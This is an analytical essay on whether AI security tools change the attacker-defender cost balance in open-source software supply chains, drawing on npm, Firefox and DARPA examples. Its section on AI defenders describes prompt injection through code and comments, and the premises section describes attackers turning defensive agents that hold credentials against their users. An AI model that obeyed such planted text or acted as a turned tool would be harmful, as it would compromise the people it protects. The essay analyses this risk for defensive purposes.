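# Does deploying AI defenders shift the offense-defense balance in software supply chains?

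## How software depends on other people's code, and what AI defenders do

A software supply chain is the set of components, tools, accounts and people through which developers write, build and deliver software. Nearly all developers use ready-made components for tasks such as formatting dates, encrypting traffic or keeping logs, and those components rely on others in turn. Many are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code. The Linux Foundation reported in 2022 that open-source components make up 70 to 90 percent of a typical codebase. The components a program needs are called its dependencies, and other people usually maintain them. One bad dependency can reach thousands of organisations, many of which do not know that they use it.

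Software companies now offer AI systems that search this code for flaws, propose fixes, review changes or vet new components. The offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed, compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. Whether these AI defenders shift it depends a good deal on where in the supply chain they work and what they are allowed to access or change.

### From a maintainer's edit to a company's product

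A small JavaScript library that formats dates, for example, might have one maintainer, a volunteer who decides what goes into it. She keeps the code on the hosting service GitHub in a repository, which stores the project's files and their history. She publishes finished versions on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript (a public store from which developers download components). GitHub also runs npm.

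She starts by editing a few lines. To do that she needs a credential, a secret such as a password or token that lets its holder act on a system. She has at least two, one for her GitHub account and one for npm. GitHub says attackers often begin by tricking maintainers into giving these up. Since June 2026, npm has frozen high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, to give the real owner time to notice.

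Strangers can also suggest edits, such as bug fixes, by opening a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and discuss before it goes in. Only the person who accepts the change needs a credential for the project. Large projects often require approval from a second person, but in a one-person project the author is often also the reviewer.

The next step is the build pipeline, an automated system that downloads the library's own dependencies, runs the tests, packs the result into a file and publishes it. To publish under the library's name on npm, the pipeline has to prove that it is allowed to, and for years it usually did so with a long-lived token stored there. Anyone who could get code to run in the pipeline might copy the token. A stranger may be able to run code there by opening a pull request, because testing the request can mean running its code before anyone has read it.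 GitHub tried to close this common weakness in June 2026 by changing its default settings. Security scanners also run in pipelines and can reach the same secrets, which attackers exploited when they compromised the scanner Trivy.

The registry has been removing those stored secrets in stages. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) introduced credentials that work for one specified pipeline and expire almost immediately. For projects that still use tokens, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) cut the default lifetime of new tokens with publishing rights from 30 days to seven and set a maximum of 90, where there had been none. These changes leave a thief much less to steal, but they do little against an attacker who controls the pipeline, because the pipeline can still publish. npm's *Staged publishing* addresses this by having the pipeline upload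 the package to a holding area, where a maintainer releases it after proving their identity a second way. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends giving pipelines permission only to stage packages, though projects can still choose direct publishing. The approval shows that a person agreed to the release, but not that they read the package. npm is also rolling out a way to approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation.

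According to *Terminology*, from the industry supply chain security framework SLSA, the basic service of a registry such as npm is to turn a package name, whose contents can change over time, into one particular file that cannot change. Anyone who can alter the link between the name and the file decides what users receive. The maintainer and the registry's staff can alter it, and the maintainer's pipeline may be able to.

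Now suppose a company that makes payroll software uses the library. The company has no credential for the library, so it cannot correct the code at the source and can only choose which version to use or stop using the library. Its build pipeline downloads the chosen version, combines it with hundreds of other components and ships the product to customers. The pipeline also holds the company's secrets, and GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* warns that a malicious package can steal them as soon as it is installed. Some secrets let a thief publish other packages, so one theft can lead to another. In September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread this way through more than 500 npm packages.

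### Flaws left by accident and code planted on purpose

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that an attacker could use. The best-known recent case is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that volunteers maintain and that Java programs use to record their activity. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, traces the flaw to July 2013, when a user requested a new feature and supplied the code, which the project's team reviewed and accepted. As far as anyone knows, nobody meant any harm, but the feature also let outsiders take control of programs that used Log4j, and the flaw remained in Log4j for eight years.

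On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the project by email. This was coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a vulnerability privately so that the maintainers can fix it before details come out. The project had a fix in its code by December 5, but people were discussing the flaw in public on December 9, a day before the official release. Updating the affected systems then took a lot of work, because thousands of other packages contained Log4j and no list existed of where it was in use. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Somewhat to its surprise, it also found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, although nobody had a reliable count.

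A malicious insertion is harmful code that someone deliberately puts into a component. It can enter at almost any point on the date library's route, and SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives a real incident for each. A contractor working on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used legitimate access to add code that redirected funds. Attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious changes. At the software company SolarWinds, intruders took over the build system and made it add their code to the product every time the system ran. More than 18,000 organisations installed the altered product. Someone also uploaded a hostile package under a name close to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool, so that people who mistyped the name would install it.

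A careful reader of the source code could have caught the SushiSwap and PHP changes. Reading SolarWinds' source would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers added the harmful code to the product later. Reading Browserify's source would not have helped either. An attacker may also earn the maintainers' trust first, as in the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024.

Both problems are large. GitHub keeps a public database of warnings about open-source packages. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts 4,101 reviewed vulnerability warnings in 2025, along with 7,197 warnings about malicious npm packages, which were up 69 percent from the year before. These counts don't measure which problem does more damage, because a single malware campaign can produce many warnings, while a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell counts only once.

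Vulnerabilities and malicious insertions require different responses from defenders. A vulnerability warning lists the first fixed version so that users can upgrade to it. A malware warning lists no such version because, according to GitHub's documentation, the only safe course is to stop using the package. (When attackers take over a legitimate package, its older releases may still be safe.) Defenders have to find and fix a vulnerability, then get the fix to everyone running the old code, normally with the maintainer's help. A malicious insertion comes from an opponent who may have taken care to make the code look harmless. Defenders have to recognise and reject it, preferably before anyone installs it.

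GitHub's staff check a vulnerability warning before it is published, since an error about which versions are affected would mislead users. Malware warnings go out without human review. GitHub argues that when a package is stealing credentials right now, "a review queue measured in days ..." Without that review, a false report could get a harmless package labeled as malware. GitHub therefore halts the whole import if a batch of reports is unexpectedly large, and can withdraw a bad batch all at once.

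The two defences can conflict, because installing updates quickly fixes vulnerabilities but also spreads poisoned releases. Dependabot is a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. Since July 2026, GitHub reports, it has waited until an ordinary release is at least three days old before proposing it, which gives others time to spot problems, but it proposes security fixes immediately.

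### The jobs of AI defenders

Many AI defenders are agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in steps without a person directing each one. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an early example, which looked for flaws by reading code, writing and running tests, and using other software tools. An agent's capabilities depend as much on its tools and credentials as on its model. An agent that can only read one repository can do limited damage, but the same model with a publishing token could send a release to every user of the date library.

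**Searching code for flaws and proposing fixes.** Codex Security, the successor to Aardvark, reads a project's code and change history. It first drafts a threat model, which describes where attackers could get in and what they would want, and the project's developers can correct it. OpenAI's *Codex Security* contrasts this with older automated methods, such as matching code against the signatures of known problems or fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks. When the system finds a possible flaw, it tries to reproduce it in an isolated copy of the software and marks the finding as validated if it succeeds. A first scan can take several hours, or days for a large repository, according to OpenAI's *FAQ*.

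The system then drafts a fix, but a person decides whether the flaw matters, whether the fix is sound and whether to put it into the code. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a similar division of work for a competing product, which reads only the repositories that its users open to it and changes nothing without their approval. These accounts come from the companies that sell the tools, so they are good evidence of what the tools are allowed to do but much weaker evidence of how well they do it. OpenAI itself advises customers to keep their existing scanners and human reviews.

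**Reviewing changes before acceptance.** The system reads a pull request, usually with the surrounding code, and writes comments for the people who decide whether to accept it. In Anthropic's Code Review, several agents examine each change in the context of the whole codebase and mark the lines where they see a problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, their findings neither approve nor block a change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it adopted the tool. The increase shows that more review took place, but not how many of the comments were right or how many concerned security.

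By default, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot leaves review comments that do not count as an approval, as GitHub's *Copilot code review* explains. Since September 2026, the people who run a repository have been able to turn on a setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a change needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). In a project that requires one approval, the human decision may then have been made when somebody turned on the setting.

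**Vetting packages.** A vetting system scans the finished package that users install, so it may catch code that was never in the repository. For a long time, researchers and automated detectors mostly did this after publication, searching the registries and reporting what they found. Many of those reports now go into a shared collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and GitHub uses that collection to issue warnings for eight families of packages.

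In July 2026 npm also began to scan each package between its upload and its release. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, blocks it or holds it for human review, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). GitHub does not specify whether a language model does any of the scanning, so npm's scanner illustrates the job but may not be an AI defender. People get involved later in this job than in the others, when they review the packages npm holds, hear appeals from publishers, and judge difficult cases such as legitimate security tools that look like malware. For packages already on the registry, the user still decides whether to turn on malware alerts and how to respond to them.

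General coding assistants such as Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code are often used to write new software, and they count as AI defenders only when they do one of the jobs above. Copilot is a defender when it reviews a developer's pull request for security problems, but not when it writes a new screen for the payroll product, since that adds code that needs checking.

Whatever their job, these systems read material that strangers wrote, including code, comments and package descriptions. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to that material so that the system will treat it as an instruction. The attack can work because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it inspects as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

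## What it means for the balance to shift

The offense-defense balance compares the two sides' costs, so it shifts towards defense when a successful attack becomes more expensive relative to the protection against it, even if both sides spend more than before.

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from political scientists who wanted to know when states would go to war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the theory to Robert Jervis, who set it out in 1978. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis argued that states feel more threatened by one another when attacking is easier than defending, and so become more inclined to attack first.

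*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million to break through, the ratio is three to one. The ratio may be quite different once the defender has spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition allows for such changes because it starts from what the defender has spent, while at least one rival definition implies a single ratio at every scale.

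Applying the idea to computers took some adjustment because hackers rarely want territory. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that the comparison has to include what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. Her test case was Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. Her policy brief for International Security, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Both sides nevertheless valued the programme at far more than they spent fighting over it. The same may be true of a popular software component. Someone who can reach thousands of companies through one package might spend ten times as much on an attack as before and still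 make a profit, so attacks could become much more expensive without becoming rarer.

### Which attackers and which defenders

Slayton also argues that the balance can be sensibly assessed only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific opponents, and not for cyberspace as a whole. Lohn reaches a similar view. He collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might affect each. He found that some get stronger, some get weaker and some hardly change. The attackers he considers include states, criminals, terrorists, activists, thrill seekers and insiders, and the defenders range from national governments to small firms. He doubts that a single balance is worth defining, and thinks the useful question is whether and how AI will change the current situation.

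In software supply chains, a thief who will take any credentials can try thousands of small packages and needs only one careless maintainer. An intelligence service targeting one payroll company has to find a component that the company uses. AI vetting at the registry could make the thief's attacks unprofitable while barely hindering the intelligence service. Defenders also differ, and one can create work for another. A company that scans the date library in an afternoon may leave the library's volunteer maintainer with weeks of repairs, so counting only the company's time would greatly understate the work of defence.

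Even in a single type of contest, the result depends on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service also kept running, they found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' and the defenders' success rates. Cost is even harder to measure. Lohn notes that estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore tend to measure proxies for cost, such as the number of flaws found or the days until a fix.

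### Relative cost, total harm and timing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that harms become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts towards defence. That is a fair expectation if nothing else changes, but Lohn expects AI to lead to more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect. If each attack becomes twice as expensive while the number of worthwhile targets triples, total harm may grow even though the balance has moved towards defence.

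In theory, harm need not rise and fall with the offense-defense balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on deterrence and any wars they fight are large. A strong attacking advantage does less damage because wars tend to be shorter and smaller. This is a model of armies, so using it to forecast harm to npm would be a stretch.

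In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding software flaws than any public model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that the share of these firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. A share can fall because the total has grown. If firms disclose 100 flaws and attackers use two, and firms later disclose 300 and attackers again use two, the share drops by two thirds although attackers have as many flaws to work with as before. Mosk reads the pattern as consistent with defenders reaching flaws before attackers did. That may well be right, but the falling share alone can't establish it.

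Harm can also fall even if attackers succeed just as often. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a formal model of attacks on AI systems to show that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. The payroll company would be much better off losing control of its systems for an hour than for a month.

Timing also makes a shift hard to measure. A secret flaw may become worthless to an attacker once a defender finds it. Lohn suggests that if AI helps defenders find flaws sooner, attackers may feel pressure to use the ones they have. The resulting burst of attacks could make a shift towards defence look like a shift towards offence to anyone counting incidents. He adds that this burst might not happen, because AI could also make flaws so plentiful for attackers that they feel no hurry. Defenders also start with years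 of old flaws to clear, so the first thorough search of neglected code may turn up far more than any later one. Figures from the first year or two of heavy AI use may therefore be a poor guide to where costs will settle.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

Better AI lets both sides search more code for the same money. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that when both sides invest more, the growth tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

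One of their illustrations is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because invaders can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, which far more than doubles the protection. The search for software flaws works similarly if the number of flaws is finite. When attackers and defenders have each found only a few, they have rarely found the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, they already know about most of those an attacker finds.

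Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts zero days, by which they mean flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defenders have not. In the simple case where both sides put in equal effort, suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them. Attackers find 100*x* flaws, and the chance that defenders missed any given one of these is 1 − *x*. On average, attackers therefore hold 100*x*(1 − *x*) flaws that the defenders don't know about.

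| Share each side finds (*x*) | Flaws attackers find | Of those, flaws defenders missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 45 | about 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |

Suppose that a new model lets each side find twice as many flaws on the same budget. If both start at 0.1, the attackers go from 9 usable flaws to 16, so each one costs them 44 percent less. If both start at 0.45, the attackers drop from about 25 usable flaws to 9, and each one costs them nearly three times as much. In this example, doubling favours the defenders if both sides were already finding more than a third of the flaws, and the attackers if both were finding less than a third.

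Nobody knows where real software sits on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. Mosk could count the flaws that firms disclosed, but not all the flaws that existed. A record year of discoveries could mean that defenders have found nearly all the flaws or that they have barely started. Diminishing returns across several tools would be a better clue. If different tools searched the same code and each new search found less, defenders would have some reason to think they were running out of flaws to find. If a single tool stops finding flaws, there may still be others that it can't detect.

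Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous. Highly developed tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defenders. If *x* is 0.2 and the defenders know half of what the attackers find, the attackers keep 10 usable flaws instead of 16. They were more confident about the long run. If defenders can find large majorities of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than developers add new ones, the picture "would seem to decisively favor defense."

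### What the example leaves out

The formula's most important omission is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. It assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers the moment a defender finds it. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, but the maintainers have time to fix only 30, chosen without knowing which ones the attackers have. The attackers then hold about 63 usable flaws, rather than the 9 the formula gives. If each side had found only 45 and the maintainers had fixed the same number, the attackers would hold about 32. So when repairs are the bottleneck, better searching on both sides helps attackers, even at the end of the curve where the formula favours defence.

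Lohn notes that organisations have historically taken much longer to install fixes than developers took to write them, because updating can force a restart, annoy users or, if the fix is faulty, cause an outage. He therefore thinks AI could do more good by helping to test fixes than by producing them faster.

The example also fixes the number of flaws at 100. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that real systems keep changing and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Majumdar and Chavan model repeated testing of AI systems, where the weaknesses are inputs that make the system misbehave, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose that each remaining weakness has at least a chance *ε* of being found in every round of testing, and that every repair works and lasts. If there are *N* weaknesses at the start, the probability that any are left after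 *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*. With 100 weaknesses and a 10 percent chance per round, that falls below 5 percent after 73 rounds. Repeated searches can therefore close every weakness even when a single search probably won't. If new weaknesses keep arriving, however, defenders may eventually fix each one without ever having all of them fixed at the same time. The result also requires that testers have some chance of finding every weakness, because any that their methods cannot detect will remain after any number of rounds.

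Real flaws also vary in their value to an attacker. Some are worthless, and Murphy and Stone observe that some notable attacks needed several flaws in combination. Their larger objection is that the scaling argument depends on defenders investing at all, and many poorly resourced organisations do not. The example also omits malicious insertions and any risk from the defenders' own tools.

### Five premises in the case for AI defenders

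To fill these gaps, someone who believes that AI defenders shift the balance towards defence needs five premises, which are partly independent. For instance, AI could prove bad at recognising planted code and still change the balance for accidental flaws.

1. **AI defenders find flaws that attackers would have used.** Mosk makes the point that finding a flaw has value only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Good evidence would be cases in which attackers already had the same flaw or were close to it, or a fall in the number of attacks through flaws unknown to the defenders. A long list of discoveries is weak evidence, because many of them may be flaws that nobody would have bothered to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss an argument by Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders have found. If that is still true, finding more flaws takes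 little away from attackers until the defenders have found most of them.

2. **Maintainers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes.** *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) stresses that a patch protects people only after someone has validated it, rolled it out and got users to adopt it. It would support the premise if the time from report to installation held steady or fell while the number of reports climbed. A growing remediation backlog, meaning reported vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet, would count against it, and so would large numbers of users on old versions. Finding and fixing multiply. If a tool finds 90 percent of a project's flaws and the maintainers fix a tenth of what it finds, only 9 percent are gone. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of attacks on unpatched flaws, likewise treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks.

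3. **Attackers gain less than defenders from the same models.** In the 100-flaw example, if defenders alone improve from 0.1 to 0.2, the attackers' 9 usable flaws become 8. If attackers alone improve, 9 become 18. Defenders do have some advantages. They may get a new model earlier, and Lohn notes that they can give their AI systems as much computing power and information as they like, while an attacker inside someone else's network has to avoid attention. Open-source code reduces the advantage, because attackers can read it too. It would count against the premise if attackers used AI to turn published fixes into working attacks before most users had updated. The premise is also a little stronger than the case strictly needs, since equal gains would still help defenders if both sides were finding most flaws and repairs kept up. Other models are less generous, and in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework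 for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) an equal speed-up on both sides leaves the long-run distribution of open flaws unchanged.

4. **AI recognises malicious insertions.** A high score on old malware proves little here, because the next attacker can rewrite the code until a detector accepts it. The best evidence would come from tests in which skilled people knew about the detector and tried to get past it, with a count of the harmless packages it wrongly blocked. There is also a problem of scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that their pattern of later defensive advantage applies to missiles fired at a ship, because every extra missile is another chance to get through and the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors. Hostile packages look more like missiles than like a border of fixed length. If vetting stops 99 percent of them, 100 uploads produce one success and 10,000 produce 100. What another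 attempt costs the attacker may therefore matter as much as the detection rate.

5. **The tools add less exposure than they remove.** An AI defender reads text written by strangers and may hold valuable credentials. Lohn warned in 2025 that attackers might not have to cause damage themselves if they could manipulate defensive agents into causing it. A tool that an attacker has made act against the people it protects is a turned tool. Long use across many projects with few such cases would support the premise, particularly if the tools held credentials worth stealing. Incidents count against it in proportion to what attackers reached, how long they had access and what the cleanup cost. The comparison is lopsided, because a break-in through a security tool usually leaves a record, while an attack that the tool prevented may leave none. A list of incidents can therefore show that the risk is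 real without showing that people would have been safer without the tool.

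## Does AI find flaws before attackers do?

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The figures in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) imply that AI searches found roughly four fifths of them. Experts had been testing this code for years, so AI can find flaws that people miss. Whether this hurts attackers depends on whether they knew about the same flaws or would soon have found them, and on whether defenders can remove flaws faster than new code adds them.

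### How an AI search runs

Firefox has thousands of source files, so a search for flaws starts with mapping the code, or at least deciding which parts matter most. Mozilla chooses files and functions partly by human judgement and partly by automated signals. It then starts many copies of an AI agent, each with one file to search.

The agent reads the file, follows its connections to other parts of the program and proposes a flaw, such as one function freeing memory that another is still using. It then writes and runs a test that should trigger the flaw. A crash of the right kind is strong evidence that the flaw is real. Mozilla had earlier tried models such as GPT-4, which only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. The newer systems run tests, so they can discard proposed flaws that they cannot reproduce.

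A test that fails to trigger a reported flaw proves much less than one that succeeds, because the flaw may exist and the test may be bad. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, sent its finalists 13 reports of flaws, five of them false. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that teams relying only on a successful test could confirm a report but not reject one. Teams that asked a model for its verdict could reject reports, but the best of them judged only 10 of the 13 correctly.

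Many agents searching at once often report the same flaw, so the system also has to remove duplicates. One finalist produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. But systems can also merge reports too freely. Some mistook five flaws in one program for a single flaw because only the line numbers differed. People then check what is left, decide how urgent each flaw is and review the fix.

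Fuzzing, the main older method, needs no understanding of the code. A fuzzer keeps the malformed inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters those again. This takes few resources and can run day and night, but it struggles when an input must satisfy strict rules to reach the flaw. A language model can read the rules and write an input that satisfies them. Mozilla's search found a flaw in how Firefox lays out tables that fuzzers had missed for years, and another flaw that was 20 years old. The methods also work well together. Mozilla built its system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, and several of the competition's finalists passed promising inputs back and forth between a model and a fuzzer.

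### A test with a known number of flaws

For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source projects, including XZ Utils and Log4j. Seven teams' systems worked on 54 million lines of code for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and fixed 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 77 and 61 percent because the organisers had counted 70 planted flaws instead of 63.

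This result is unusually informative because the total number of flaws was known, whereas with ordinary software nobody can say what share a search has found. But it probably overstates the systems' ability. The 86 percent combines the finds of seven teams, and the organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones. They also made some flaws easy to find, to test whether the systems could fix them.

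Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws, and it found 34 under favourable conditions. (Some of the team work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system.) The AI systems found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed. The other 32, more than half, were within reach of a tool that attackers have had for years. Of the 22, 15 came from tasks in which the systems knew which recent changes to examine. The result is therefore better evidence for AI review of pull requests, where the reviewer has the same hint, than for AI searches of millions of lines of old code.

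AI was less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Code the planted flaws, with a working demonstration of each. It produced patches for 53 of them that passed every automated test, but human reviewers found that 20 of those patches were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying flaw in place.

### Results in real browsers

In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks searching nearly 6,000 Firefox files with its model Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). Some of the other 90 reports may describe real bugs that don't affect security.

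Mozilla then built its own search system and added Claude Mythos Preview to it after getting early access to the model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger a flaw rated high, but an attacker could not necessarily have used that flaw to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox that limits the damage, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws. Mozilla mostly rates flaws by how the program crashes and seldom builds attacks to test them, so it is unclear how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

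Other companies have reported similar results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real. OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known flaws to be more serious than previously believed. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June, according to 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026). The same article describes the head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, as fairly optimistic that his engineers are fixing flaws before attackers can use them.

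Mozilla has its own reasons to check the bug reports it receives, so its severity ratings are stronger evidence than a developer's description of its own model. But Pesoli and colleagues point out that the public record is skewed. Most published searches come from rich organisations with good results, and a company whose search produced mostly false alarms has little reason to write about it.

### What a valid finding costs

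Pesoli and colleagues also offer a simple way to compare searches. Let *G* be the cost of generating candidates, meaning suspected flaws, and *V* the cost of checking them. If there are *N* candidates and a share *p* of them are genuine vulnerabilities, then

cost per valid finding = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *p*).

If a system produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $20,000 and checking each one costs $100, the total is $120,000. Each valid finding costs $200 if 60 percent of the candidates are valid, but $2,400 if only 5 percent are. In both cases, a free model would reduce the total by only a sixth, because the rest is spent on checking. Automatic tests that cut the cost of checking to $10 per candidate would save much more, lowering the $2,400 to $600. This calculation excludes the cost of fixing flaws and does not show who pays. When a finder submits unchecked candidates, maintainers bear most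 of the cost.

The published figures rarely include everything the formula needs. Anthropic reported that 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 before checking. The run that found the most famous flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. For the 112 Firefox reports, Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spent between half an hour and two hours on each. Checking would then have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. These labour figures are guesses, but they suggest that checking can cost as much as running the model.

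The cost per success in DARPA's figures depends heavily on how successes are counted. DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, counting each team's successes separately even when several teams had found the same flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. But this second figure overstates the cost of finding a flaw, since the money also paid for patches and for seven teams to do the same work.

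In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits (working attacks on particular software), reportedly offered up to $3 million for one against Chrome. Pesoli and colleagues stress that such prices are for exclusive, reliable access, often through several flaws in combination. A $200 finding is worth far less to a criminal. But if the defender finds one of the flaws that a criminal's attack relies on, fixing it may break the whole attack, which could be very expensive for the criminal.

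### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

Security researchers were debating this long before language models. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders find, and questioned whether searching for flaws did much good. If he was right, a defender who publishes a flaw removes a small danger but alerts every attacker to it before many users have fixed it.

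*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, gives the best look at the attackers' side. It uses data on more than 200 exploits for zero-days, flaws that had no public fix when the owners acquired the exploits. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years before someone else disclosed the flaw. Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile.

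In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in products that included Firefox, Chrome and Android. Their estimate was much higher, with 15 to 20 percent of the vulnerabilities having at least two independent discoverers within a year. The difference is large enough to change the conclusion. An attacker who starts with 100 secret flaws and loses 5.7 percent a year still has about 75 after five years. At 17.5 percent a year, the midpoint of the higher estimate, about 38 are left.

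The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted repeat discoveries among flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. Those people may have been working on the same popular products for the same rewards, which would raise the rate. RAND compared a private collection of exploits with public disclosures. That comparison is much closer to the question here, but it covered only one collection, and the owners may have favoured flaws they expected to stay hidden.

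AI could raise the rate considerably if both sides run similar models over the same code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the company has seen no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot, and that the model has found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, AI defenders can at least find the same kinds of flaws as human attackers. But a large program can contain hundreds of flaws of each kind, so the two sides could still find mostly different ones.

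There are a few direct signs that AI systems find the same flaws as other searchers. The systems in DARPA's competition found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, by DARPA's count, and one project's maintainers had found and fixed one of them in parallel. Others may also already know about old flaws. Pesoli and colleagues observe that governments' contractors and exploit sellers have been searching mature software for more than two decades. When an AI finds a 20-year-old flaw, we know only that it was still unfixed. An attacker may have known about it for years, in which case the discovery was worth far more than its severity rating suggests.

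Companies could say much more about overlap if they published their duplicates. Suppose two searches of the same version of a program find 200 and 100 flaws, and 50 appear on both lists. The first search found half of the second search's 100 flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 400. If only 10 appear on both lists, the same reasoning gives 2,000. The method assumes that the searches are independent, and two similar models that miss the same flaws would make the estimate too low. Even so, a rough total would be more useful than another count of discoveries. Mozilla's system removes duplicates before engineers see the reports, and OpenAI's 81 includes only new flaws, so neither figure can be used for this calculation.

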